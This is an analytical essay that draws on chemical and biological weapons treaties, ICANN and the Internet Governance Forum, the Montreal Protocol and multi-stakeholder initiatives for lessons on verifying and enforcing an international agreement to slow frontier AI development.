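The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and bans chemical weapons outright. Its members declared about 72,000 tonnes of them, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the declared stock. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections.

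Ordinary industry was the harder problem, because it uses some of the same chemicals as weapons makers. Thiodiglycol is used in ink and can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, is a raw material for plastics. Negotiators had to write rules for factories that they didn't own and mostly didn't understand, so from the late 1980s the American, European and Japanese chemical trade associations advised them. Companies in more than a dozen countries let officials run trial inspections at working plants. The trials showed what inspectors needed to see and which records would reveal how a company made its products.

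American chemical companies later lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention. None of them wanted to sell nerve gas, so they gave up very little by supporting it. They wanted to distance themselves from poison gas after Iraq made its own with imported ingredients. The convention also restricts chemical trade with countries outside it, and the companies' association thought they could lose about $600 million a year in exports if the United States didn't join.

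The convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how useful they are for weapons and how much industry needs them. A plant's yearly output determines whether it must be declared and whether inspectors may make routine visits.

| Chemicals | Example | Declare above | Open to inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: almost no peaceful use | Sarin | 100 grams | Every declared facility |
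| Schedule 2: some peaceful uses | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg to 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: industry makes them in bulk | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Most other organic chemicals | Many plastics ingredients | 200 tonnes, or 30 for some containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Governments must report planned production of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals at least 60 days before the year begins, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. They report past production within 90 days after the year ends. Inspectors can therefore compare a plant's planned production with its actual production.

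The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections in 2024 and again in 2025, down from 241 per year before the pandemic. The UK government's *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* notes that the OPCW's budget restores the higher figure in 2027. Roughly 5,000 sites are open to inspection, so visiting each once would take about twenty years even at 241 inspections per year. Inspectors visit the riskier plants more often and the others very rarely.

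### Managed access, and the inspection nobody has asked for

Inspectors and companies get along partly because "managed access" rules let a host show that a site complies with the convention without revealing everything in it. The host may cover equipment, switch off screens, lock away papers unrelated to the inspection, or let the inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening them all. If the host refuses access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way. The inspectors' chemical analysers can also run in a "blinded" mode, in which the software reports only chemicals relevant to the convention and hides the rest of the sample's contents. Inspectors already use this simple form of privacy-preserving verification.

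Britain helped to develop the idea by staging practice inspections at its own military bases, and concluded that it could protect unrelated secrets and still satisfy an inspector. This mattered for the convention's strongest tool, the challenge inspection, which any member can demand at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused member can't refuse. Three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council can block a request they consider abusive, but only within 12 hours. If they don't block it, the host can still keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they enter the country. The United States originally wanted much faster access, but retreated for the same reason as in the INF talks.

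No government has ever requested a challenge inspection. A request publicly accuses another government. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks careless or dishonest, and it may have had to reveal how its spies work. The accused can also demand an inspection in return. Governments have preferred to ask questions privately, and each year without a challenge makes the first one harder to request. The OPCW's staff can't request one themselves. Its director-general said in March, about the alleged use of chemical weapons in Sudan, that the staff have "no authority to act on [their] own initiative."

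The INF quota visits avoided this problem because each side was expected to use them. Each challenge inspection in MIRI's draft treaty would follow a formal accusation. Parties to an AI agreement would probably make more use of visits that need no stated reason.

### Syria's missing weapons

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by mid-2014 the declared stock had left the country or been destroyed under inspection. But the declaration was incomplete, and Syria's air force used sarin again in 2017.

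OPCW experts had been asking about the gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration since 2014. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) says they had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven, and that more than 100 places may have been involved in the weapons programme. They got proper access only after the Assad government fell in December 2024.

Even with access, the inspectors could not examine everything they learned about. In August 2025 former weapons experts told them about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The inspectors waited until it was safe to visit, and when they arrived in January the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on December 24 and that they had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard.

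In June 2026 the new authorities amended the declaration, adding facilities, munitions and storage sites that the old government had left out. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July, although 19 of the 26 issues were still open, as the Syrian Network for Human Rights points out. The inspectors had checked the declared stock properly, but nobody could confirm the extent of the undeclared stock until the government that hid it was gone. A register of AI chips would similarly let inspectors check the declared chips but not confirm how many had been left out.

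### Why biology got no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then built the largest germ-weapons programme in history, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected it existed, especially after an anthrax leak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they grasped its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

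In 1991 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention asked government experts, known as VEREX, whether the ban could be verified. The experts examined 21 measures, including satellite images, sampling and permanent monitoring. They reported in 1993 that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could help. Germs are much harder to check than missiles or bulk chemicals, partly because the same fermenter can grow a vaccine or a weapon. A vial can also be grown into a stockpile in days, so the quantity a laboratory holds means little, and staff can destroy the evidence by sterilising it before an inspector arrives.

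Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995, and in March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text of about 210 pages. It would have required countries to declare their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and some production plants. Inspectors would have made a limited number of visits to declared sites chosen at random, and members could have requested investigations of suspected breaches.

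On July 25, 2001, the United States rejected the text and said that no redrafting would fix it. Its envoy, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol wouldn't catch cheats and would put American biodefence work and companies' secrets at risk. The other countries didn't want to go on without the United States, and the talks collapsed. Defenders of the protocol thought Mahley was asking too much of it. They wanted to make cheating riskier and more expensive, and had never expected to catch every cheat.

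The worry about companies' secrets came largely from the drug industry. Its American trade association, PhRMA, opposed routine visits to plants that were not under suspicion. A chemical company's know-how is usually spread across a whole process, but a biotechnology company's most valuable secret may be a single strain of microbe, and an inspector who left with a few cells on a swab could in principle grow more. Britain and several other countries held practice visits at drug and vaccine plants and reported that managed access could deal with this risk. American drug companies never advocated for the protocol as chemical companies had for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

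It is hard to tell how much the companies' opposition affected the outcome, because the US government also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed several classified biodefence projects. In one, a team had built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from ordinary commercial parts, to see whether terrorists could do the same without attracting attention.

The members put verification back on the agenda in 2022 by setting up a working group, which holds its last scheduled session from December 7 to 11, 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that they had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the group's draft text by August. But the verification clauses under negotiation that month dealt with what future discussions might cover, so the members were further from inspections than that figure suggests. Leonardo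 Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding."

| Agreement | Written duty? | Outside check? | Cost of a breach? | Changed conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Yes | The other side's inspectors, until 2001 | The other side could rearm | Yes, 2,692 missiles destroyed, but Russia later built a new one |
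| New START | Yes | The other side's inspectors, until 2020 | The other side could stop cooperating | Yes, as far as anyone could confirm |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | OPCW inspectors | Lost voting rights, sanctions | Yes, though Syria kept and used some weapons |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | None | None set in advance | Not in the Soviet Union |

### Is a data centre more like a missile or a microbe?

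INF inspectors had to find out whether banned missiles existed. The part of an AI agreement that most resembles their work at the Votkinsk missile plant is counting AI chips as they leave the factory, as MIRI proposes. Inspectors could count chips at the gate without seeing how the plant works. Once the chips are installed, counting them is no longer enough, because an SS-20 missile was illegal wherever it was, whereas a chip is legal until its owner uses it for a forbidden training run. Inspectors who saw a model destroyed also couldn't tell whether other copies remained, because a model is a file.

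AI is closer to chemistry in its mixture of peaceful and dangerous uses. A rule that makes developers report training runs above one size and admit inspectors above another would work much like the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of chemicals. But chemical companies could accept inspectors easily because the convention banned something they didn't want to do, whereas a slowdown would restrict AI companies' main business. A ban on helping terrorists make bioweapons would be closer to the chemical precedent, and AI companies would probably accept it about as easily.

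People disagree most about how easily AI development could be hidden. Anthropic's view is that training runs are easier to conceal than missile silos. AI Frontiers disagrees, arguing that a large AI project would be hard to hide and that inspectors who could count warheads in Siberia and North Dakota "can certainly check worklogs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen."

Anthropic and AI Frontiers are both partly right, because they are talking about different things. Anthropic's point is strongest for a forbidden run inside a known data centre, and AI Frontiers' is strongest for the building itself. Chips can't be grown in a laboratory as pathogens can, so inspectors could use a chip register to trace them in a way that biological inspectors could never have traced pathogens.

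Advocates also expect a secret project's staff to reveal it. Biopreparat is evidence against this, because its scale stayed hidden for about fifteen years despite its huge workforce. The Soviet Union was unusually closed, and a defector did eventually expose the programme, but a secret AI project would have to be exposed far sooner.

AI also changes much faster than the weapons these treaties covered. The INF Treaty defined missiles by their range, and that definition was still usable when the treaty ended after 31 years. OPCW members first changed the chemical weapons convention's schedules of chemicals in 2019, 22 years after the convention took effect, to add the Novichok nerve agents. A limit on training compute might need changing every year.

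The INF Treaty's inspections were set up fairly quickly, though Anthropic worries that there isn't time to build a similar regime for AI. American inspectors reached Votkinsk in July 1988, sixteen months after Washington proposed inspections anywhere at any time. But nearly two decades of arms talks and satellite surveillance had come first, and the Soviet leader badly wanted a treaty. An AI agreement could move as quickly only if both governments wanted it that much.

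Private companies own the AI laboratories, so inspectors would need legal access to private property, as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States had to pass a new law before foreign inspectors could enter private plants, and inspections of its chemical industry began only in 2000, three years late. The law requires a warrant if an owner refuses entry. It also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, although the convention gives members no such right. Congress might well want the same exception for AI, and China would then want one too.

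An AI company's secrets are more like a drug company's than a chemical company's. Model weights, like a strain of microbe, are small enough to carry out of the building and sufficient to reproduce the product. If AI companies react as the drug makers did, they could help defeat an agreement that their leaders have asked for.

A frontier AI company could hold trial inspections, as the chemical industry did, to learn early which records inspectors need and which they can do without. It would invite people to act as a rival state's inspectors for a few weeks. METR's evaluators at Anthropic are already doing something close to this, though nobody has asked them to play that role.

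## Two internet forums: ICANN and the Internet Governance Forum

Arms treaties bind governments, which then have to bind their own companies, whereas the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) binds companies directly. ICANN, a Californian non-profit, coordinates the system of internet names, and companies that sell those names have to follow the policies its participants agree on. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting, brings together much the same kinds of people but can't require anyone to do anything.

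| Forum | Written duty? | Outside check? | Cost of a breach? | Changed conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICANN | Yes, in contracts | ICANN's compliance office | Loss of the right to sell names | Yes |
| IGF | None | None | None | Hard to trace |

### How ICANN makes a rule

The domain name system turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a computer. The root, at the top of the system, is a file that lists who runs each ending, such as .com or .org. A registry keeps the master list of names under one ending, as Verisign does for .com. Registrars, such as GoDaddy, sell the names to the public. ICANN contracts with the registries of generic endings (those that don't belong to a country) and accredits the registrars that sell names under them.

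Policies for generic names go through the council of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO). ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) divide the council's 20 voting members into two houses. The house for companies with ICANN contracts has seven votes: three for registries, three for registrars and one for a member chosen by a nominating committee. The other house has 13: six for business users, trademark owners and internet providers, six for non-commercial groups, and one for another member chosen by the nominating committee.

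Under ICANN's *Annex A*, staff report on a problem, the council votes to start work, a working group drafts recommendations, and the public comments on them. A policy that puts new duties on the companies generally needs two-thirds of each house, or three-quarters of one and a majority of the other. The board must then adopt it unless more than two-thirds of the directors, at least 11 of 16, decide it would be bad for ICANN or its community.

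These thresholds protect the companies well. A new duty needs at least four of the seven votes in their house, so it cannot pass without three of the six registry and registrar members. The other groups are less protected. If six of the seven votes in the companies' house are in favour, a policy needs only seven of the 13 votes in the other house, so it can pass even if all six commercial members, or all six non-commercial ones, vote against it.

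The result is a consensus policy, which ICANN (2021) defines as one that binds registries and registrars through their contracts. The companies therefore promise to follow rules that nobody has written yet. Network Solutions, which then ran .com, accepted this in 1999 after talks with ICANN and the US government. In return, the contract limited future rules to certain subjects, mainly disputes over domain names and matters that must be handled the same way across the internet. AI companies might likewise be more willing to accept a technical body that can lower a training cap if its rules could cover compute and waiting times but not prices or products.

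### A dispute over a name

ICANN's procedure for disputes over domain names, the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy, dates from 1999. In 2025 a fraudster used a domain name to try to divert $800,000 to a fraudulent bank account, and nearly succeeded. The affected company took the matter to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency (case D2025-3149). WIPO lists the case among those that helped to stop this kind of fraud.

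In a case like this, a company complains to WIPO or another approved provider and pays a fee, which starts at $1,500 at WIPO. The company must prove to one or three panellists that the name is confusingly similar to its trademark, that the name's holder has no legitimate interest in it, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. If the company succeeds, the panel orders the registrar to cancel or transfer the name. The registrar does so unless the holder goes to court within ten business days.

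ICANN's *Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2023) requires registrars to follow this procedure and to make every customer agree that a dispute can end in the suspension, cancellation or transfer of the name. A company in France can therefore recover a name from an anonymous fraudster abroad without identifying them and without a treaty between the two countries.

WIPO handled a record 6,282 disputes in 2025, up from 6,168 the year before, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). WIPO and Forum, the other large provider, together decided 8,236 cases that year.

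The procedure works partly because it requires little of the registrar, which changes a database entry and may lose one customer. The trade news site Domain Incite reported that registrars told ICANN they knew of no major problems with the policy and didn't want a full review. AI companies would have much more to lose from a cap on training.

### How a registrar loses its accreditation

ICANN's compliance office can demand a registrar's records, audit it and give it 21 days to correct a breach. If the registrar doesn't, ICANN can end its accreditation. *“Bulletproof” registrar takes a bullet to the head* (Murphy, 2026) describes how this happened to Trustname.com, an Estonian registrar that advertised its service as "bulletproof".

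Customers of the registrar Trustname had been impersonating banks and a tax agency. ICANN's *Notice of Breach of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2026), dated June 10, found that the company had closed some abuse reports without investigating, in some cases because the person complaining used a free email service. ICANN sent three more notices that summer, announced on August 27 that it would terminate Trustname's accreditation, and did so on September 11. CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate* explains that other registrars would take over Trustname's domain names so that its honest customers would keep theirs.

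This is a severe penalty, but it came slowly. Trustname had promised improvements in February, almost seven months before it lost its accreditation. Between January and August, the typical share of its names reported for phishing rose from about 0.7% to about 10%. A large hidden data centre could exceed the training cap in MIRI's draft treaty long before a process like this ended.

ICANN also penalizes registrars for unpaid fees more often than for abuse. In 2025 it sent ten notices of breach and eight of termination, all to registrars and none to registries. Seven of the ten breach notices cited unpaid fees, and two cited a failure to stop abuse. ICANN has never had to test whether it could take .com, which has more than 150 million names, away from Verisign, the registry that runs it. A regulator might find it just as hard to cut off an AI company that hospitals and banks depend on.

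The office gets many complaints from outsiders, but few it can use. *Contractual Compliance Report* (Hedlund, 2026) records 4,420 new abuse complaints in April 2026, more than four times the previous year's monthly average. Of all the complaints ICANN received that month, 93.8% fell outside its contracts or were otherwise invalid. Since July 2025, the office has also been auditing the registrars with the most reported abuse, without waiting for complaints.

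### Governments, and complaints about capture

Governments have an advisory committee at ICANN but no vote on its board, and their officials can't serve as directors. The board needs 60% of its votes, ten of 16, to reject committee advice that no government formally objected to. In 2013 the committee advised ICANN to refuse Amazon's application to run .amazon, which Brazil and Peru opposed. ICANN refused it the next year. An independent review panel sided with Amazon in 2017, and ICANN approved the application in 2019.

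The US government used to have a much stronger position. ICANN managed the root under a contract with the Commerce Department, which could have given the work to someone else. The plan was always to hand management of the root over to the private sector, and InternetNews' *ICANN Passes New Bylaws to Answer Critics* reports that ICANN told the department early on that it was ready to begin. The contract didn't end until October 1, 2016. Senator Ted Cruz warned that the handover would help authoritarian governments censor the internet, but no government has taken control of ICANN since. A body representing ICANN's various communities now appoints the directors, other than the president, and can remove them.

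One of critics' two main complaints about who controls ICANN is that the industry has too much influence over its own regulator. ICANN depends on fees from registries and registrars, and some of the fees need approval from registrars that together pay two-thirds of the total. In 2019 ICANN removed the price cap on .org names, although most of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed this. Later that year an investment firm advised by a former ICANN chief executive tried to buy the .org registry for $1.1 billion. ICANN blocked the sale in 2020, after California's attorney general objected.

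The other is that ICANN declares consensus when important groups still disagree. Domain Incite's *Ducos a shoo-in for GNSO Council chair* describes a vote in which four members representing businesses and trademark owners opposed a policy and lost. One of them, Paul McGrady, said the working group's report "reflects consensus where there really wasn't any."

ICANN's attempts to satisfy everyone also take a long time. In 2016 its board approved a plan to accredit services that hide the identity of a domain name's owner. In April 2026, according to Hedlund's report, staff were still working on how to implement it. Such a process would be too slow for a training cap that needed tightening every year.

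### The Internet Governance Forum

The IGF came out of a dispute over ICANN. At the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, which ended in Tunis in 2005, many governments objected to the American role in managing the root and wanted an intergovernmental body to take over. The United States refused. The compromise left ICANN in place and created a forum where anyone could discuss internet policy. The summit's closing agreement gave the forum "no oversight function" and described it as non-binding.

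The forum first met in Athens in 2006. It has since produced reports and working groups on particular subjects. It has also produced more than 170 national, regional and youth forums, according to the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). Governments adopted that document on December 17, 2025, making the IGF permanent. Until then its mandate had needed periodic renewal, most recently for ten years. The Assembly also asked for a plan for stable funding and called on UN bodies to take the forum's results into account, though nobody has to act on them. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* reports that governments still disagreed about how far to share internet governance with companies and civil society, and gives 2035 as the date of the next review.

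The forum's defenders argue that its discussions shape other bodies' decisions. Governments can explore an idea there without committing themselves, and people who meet there may later negotiate elsewhere. For example, an IGF working group wrote a charter of human rights for the internet in 2010 and 2011. The group's members credit the charter with influencing a guide to internet users' rights that the Council of Europe's 47 member governments adopted in 2014. The connection is real, but the guide explains existing rights and creates no new ones, and it had many other sources.

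The UN's dialogue on AI has much the same design, so it could have the same kind of influence. The EU's code of practice achieved more because a regulator was waiting to use what the participants wrote.

### What could play the part of the root for AI?

A registrar obeys ICANN because it can't sell generic domain names without accreditation. An AI equivalent would need to control something that developers can't do without. For example, suppliers of chips or cloud computing might agree to serve only accredited developers. To be accredited, a developer would agree by contract to admit inspectors and to follow rules adopted later on a limited range of subjects.

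| Resource | Who controls it | How a developer could manage without it |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | A few manufacturers, and the governments that license exports | Keep using its old chips, buy smuggled ones, or find a supplier outside the system |
| Cloud computing | Mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Build its own data centres |
| Insurance | Insurance companies | Cover its own losses, unless a law requires insurance |
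| Market access | Governments | Sell elsewhere, or use its models only for its own research |

Insurance looks weakest. An insurer could charge careless developers more, but no insurer could pay for the worst disasters people fear from AI. ICANN required registrars to carry insurance but dropped the rule in 2015, according to a note on its *Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2009). Market access can be powerful, as the EU's AI Act shows, but it has little effect on a company that keeps its best model for internal research.

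Withholding cloud access would work well against Anthropic, which depends on enormous contracts for computing power, but would not affect Google, which owns its data centres. Google also rents computing to rivals, so it would be enforcing rules against its own competitors. If the cloud companies agreed among themselves to cut off a developer, they could face the same antitrust problems as a pacing agreement, so they would probably need a law authorising them to do it.

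Chips are the closest equivalent to the DNS root, because few companies can make them and every frontier developer needs them. But a registrar needs the registries' cooperation every day, whereas a chip keeps working after its maker stops selling to the owner. If rivals doubled their compute every year, a developer that started level with them but lost access to new chips would have half their compute after one year and a quarter after two. That would hurt a developer that cheated, but it might already have finished the forbidden training run. Requiring chips to have a regularly renewed licence to operate would solve this problem for new sales, but not for the millions of chips already in use.

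People also use the same root because a name is only useful if it leads everyone to the same place. Someone could set up a rival root and sell names in it, but hardly anyone would be able to reach those names. No AI resource gives people the same reason to stay in a shared system. A model works just as well if nobody else recognises the company that trained it, and China could build its own supply of chips and use them to train models outside the system.

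ICANN's control also came from the United States government, which already controlled the root and gave ICANN the job of managing it. ICANN therefore never had to persuade the industry to create a resource it could withhold. For chips, the United States would probably have to do something similar, together with Taiwan and the Netherlands, where the key manufacturers are based.

Other countries tolerate ICANN's control partly because ICANN avoids using that control against them. Country endings such as .cn and .ru remain largely outside its contracts. When Ukraine asked ICANN to remove .ru from the root after Russia's invasion in 2022, ICANN refused and said it had to stay neutral. China would probably see an accreditation scheme for AI chips as another American export control unless it helped to run the scheme and could buy chips under the same rules as everyone else.

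## Why some agreements bound and others did not

ICANN can bind companies because they need something it controls. Governments used similar leverage under the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in fridges, spray cans and insulating foam. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The Protocol is probably the closest precedent for a negotiated slowdown of a technology that companies were still selling at a profit.

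### A ban that tightened as it went

Governments started with the Vienna Convention of 1985, which the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* calls a "stepping stone". Under it, they promised to cooperate on future measures but didn't have to cut anything. The first version of the Montreal Protocol was also fairly mild, but its members tightened it twice in five years.

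| Year agreed | What richer countries had to do about the main CFCs |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Freeze production and use at 1986 levels from 1989, then halve them from 1998 |
| 1990 | Stop by 2000 |
| 1992 | Stop by 1996 |

Members could move this quickly because an unusual rule lets a two-thirds vote bring forward the end date for any chemical already on the Protocol's list. The new date binds every member without further ratification. A training cap that had to fall every year would need a similar rule.

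Each member reports every year how much of each chemical it produced, imported and exported. Expert panels advise on the science and on replacements. The technology panel includes industry engineers because they know which replacements work, but governments set the limits.

DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, at first resisted limits on them. It told the US Congress in 1987 that there was no imminent crisis, and its chairman later wrote to the Senate that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts, according to Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. In March 1988, weeks after that letter, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. New evidence of ozone loss had come out that month. But CFCs also brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and the company expected to sell the replacements, whereas frontier models are the main business of Anthropic and OpenAI.

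Members of the Montreal Protocol may not trade CFCs with non-members, or buy fridges and other goods containing CFCs from them. So each new member made it more expensive for the remaining countries to stay out. Poorer countries got about ten extra years to comply and a fund, set up in 1990, to pay for new equipment. China and India joined only after the richer countries had agreed to the fund. Every country eventually joined, which UNEP's *About Montreal Protocol* describes as rare for a treaty.

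### The CFC-11 that nobody had reported

CFC-11 was mostly used to make insulating foam, and production for such uses was supposed to have ended everywhere by 2010. Old foam still leaks the gas, but scientists expected the amount in the air to fall a little faster each year. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues found that after 2012 the amount fell only about half as fast as before (*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, 2018).

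They calculated that emissions had averaged 54,000 tonnes a year from 2002 to 2012 and 67,000 tonnes from 2014 to 2016. The increase was about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006.

Other measurements pointed to a new source in the Northern Hemisphere. The difference in concentration between the two hemispheres had grown by half. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia. Montzka and colleagues also considered explanations that did not involve new production. Changes in the winds of the upper atmosphere might account for up to half of the apparent increase. Old foam could explain it only if the share of stored gas that leaks each year had doubled in 15 years, which they thought improbable. They concluded that someone was making CFC-11 without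 reporting it.

Within weeks, journalists and campaigners found foam makers in China who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheap. In 2019, measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan traced at least 40–60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government inspected factories and closed illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about 52,000 tonnes a year. The Protocol's other members pressed China for information but don't appear to have penalised it.

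Outsiders caught the cheating without entering a factory, and it largely stopped, but detection took more than five years. At 13,000 tonnes a year, five years of extra emissions come to 65,000 tonnes, and more of the gas remains in new foam. The Protocol's own reporting system had missed the production entirely. EIA, a campaign group, says the system still has gaps and complains that commercial confidentiality keeps production figures even from the Protocol's technology panel.

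An AI agreement wouldn't have this help, because a secret training run releases no airborne material that a distant sensor could detect.

### Do treaties work?

The Montreal Protocol is a famous success, so it may not be typical. Steven Hoffman of York University in Canada led a ten-year review of the evidence on treaties in general, published in PNAS in 2022. According to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties. They combined the results of the 82 better ones.

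Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall. Poirier and Hoffman also report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only one of the four design features they examined that was associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

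This finding counts against the hope that verification will make a slowdown hold, but there are reasons not to read too much into it. The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes the INF Treaty and would exclude a deal between the United States and China. In many of the treaties it covered, oversight means a committee reading reports that governments write about themselves, which is a much weaker check than measuring missiles at a factory gate. Enforcement also usually depends on some form of verification, because nobody can punish a breach they haven't noticed.

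The review's scoring method also favours subjects with good data. To compare very different outcomes, the review converted each result to a Z-statistic, which divides the size of an effect by the uncertainty in measuring it. Suppose two treaties each cut child labour by two percentage points, but the uncertainty is half a point in one study and two points in the other. The first treaty scores 4 and the second scores 1 for the same effect. Trade statistics are unusually plentiful and precise, which may explain part of the gap between trade treaties and the rest.

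Treaties from larger negotiating forums tended to have weaker effects, perhaps because getting many countries to agree weakens the text. The measured effects were larger at signing than when a treaty came into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest the negotiation itself may change how governments behave.

### Countries join treaties they already mean to keep

Most countries obey most of the treaties they sign, even where nobody would punish them for a breach. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that this may be because the treaties require little that countries wouldn't have done anyway, and so doesn't show that punishment hardly matters, as some scholars had concluded. The paper compares this to a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the school orchestras. She counts wrong notes at concerts,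 finds no more than in a district without cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that her orchestras now play easier pieces.

Governments tend to join treaties that ask for what they already intend to do. In a hypothetical case, 60 of 100 countries already intend to do what a treaty asks. All 60 join, along with ten others that then break it. About 86% of members comply and none of the 30 non-members behave as the treaty asks, so the treaty looks very effective even though it hasn't changed any country's behavior.

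von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested this on an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments. An earlier study by the political scientist Beth Simmons had found that countries accepting the rule tended to keep it. After correcting for the reasons countries accept it, including ones that researchers can't observe directly, von Stein found that the commitment itself had little power to constrain them. Simmons and a co-author replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can attract willing countries and restrain them as well. They also argued that von Stein's method relied on strong statistical assumptions, and that selection explained little of the difference between the two sets of results. The dispute is partly about technique, but both sides accept that a high rate of compliance proves little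 by itself.

Downs and colleagues would instead judge a treaty by its depth of cooperation, meaning how far it makes a country depart from what it would otherwise have done. By this measure, some well-known arms agreements were shallow. SALT II, signed in 1979, let each side increase its number of nuclear weapons by 50–70%.

Deeper agreements need heavier penalties, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose a cheat gains G once, and the others respond by suspending the agreement for n years, which costs the cheat L a year. Let d be the value today of a dollar next year. The threat deters cheating if

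G ≤ L × (d + d² + … + dⁿ)

With d at 0.95, the sum in brackets is about 1.9 for a two-year suspension and never exceeds 19, however long the suspension lasts. In Downs and colleagues' trade example, countries would charge each other 100% tariffs without a treaty. A threat to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to support a 5% cut in tariffs, but even a threat to cancel it permanently can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

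A government would therefore cheat if it valued a secret lead in AI more than 19 years of the slowdown's benefits, however firmly its rivals threatened to resume development. To deter it, they would also have to threaten something else, such as cutting off its supply of chips.

Downs and colleagues thought the Montreal Protocol was shallow too, with "little incentive to defect", noting that most of the early cuts in CFC emissions came before countries had ratified it. That description fits the first version well but the full ban much less so, since by 2013 some manufacturers found CFC-11 worth making illegally. Environmental agreements in general seem to follow the pattern in the algebra. Across one set of them, depth and the strength of enforcement had a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match.

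### The record of multi-stakeholder initiatives

Governments don't have to join the forums that companies and campaigners set up together. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) assesses 40 of these forums, which set international standards affecting human rights in places such as coffee farms, mines and clothing factories. The group, which began the work at Harvard Law School in 2010, interviewed hundreds of people, read more than 1,500 pages of procedures and watched some of the forums' meetings.

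MSI Integrity concludes that the experiment with these initiatives "has failed" as a way of holding companies to account. Most of them never required an unannounced inspection, and only half of those that monitored their members published the reports. Of 18 that could discipline members, 11 listed the ones they had suspended or expelled. In the worst cases, companies left rather than fix a problem. MSI Integrity still thinks these forums are good places to learn, experiment and build trust, and wants governments to add binding rules.

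Bennett Freeman, who helped to found or run four of the best-known initiatives, objects in Harvard International Human Rights Clinic's *Time to Bury MSIs?* that their founders never meant them to replace governments. He also points out that it is hard to demonstrate abuses that didn't happen. He is defending his own work, but the second point is sound. MSI Integrity found that only five of the 20 oldest initiatives had, in the previous five years, directly measured their effects on the people they were meant to protect. This shows that little is known about the initiatives' effects, but not that they had none. Freeman also concedes flaws, including the absence of trade unions from the board of the Fair Labor Association, which monitors clothing factories.

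The partnerships between governments, companies and campaigners that the UN registered after its 2002 development summit did no better. *Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development* (Pattberg and Widerberg, 2015) covers 340 of them, at least five years after they began. About 38% had produced little or nothing measurable, and another 86 had done something other than what they had announced. The activities of the remaining 129 matched their stated goals. Only 30% of the partnerships seemed to have any staff.

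Pattberg and Widerberg count the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, among the highly effective exceptions. It is also one of the 40 bodies MSI Integrity examined. Pattberg and Widerberg asked whether the council helped solve the problem it took on, while MSI Integrity asked whether such bodies protect people from abuse by companies.

### The cases side by side

| Agreement or forum | Written duty? | Outside check? | Cost of a breach? | Changed conduct? | Who supplied the force |
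|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Independent air measurements | Possible loss of trade and aid | Yes | Trade limits and a fund |
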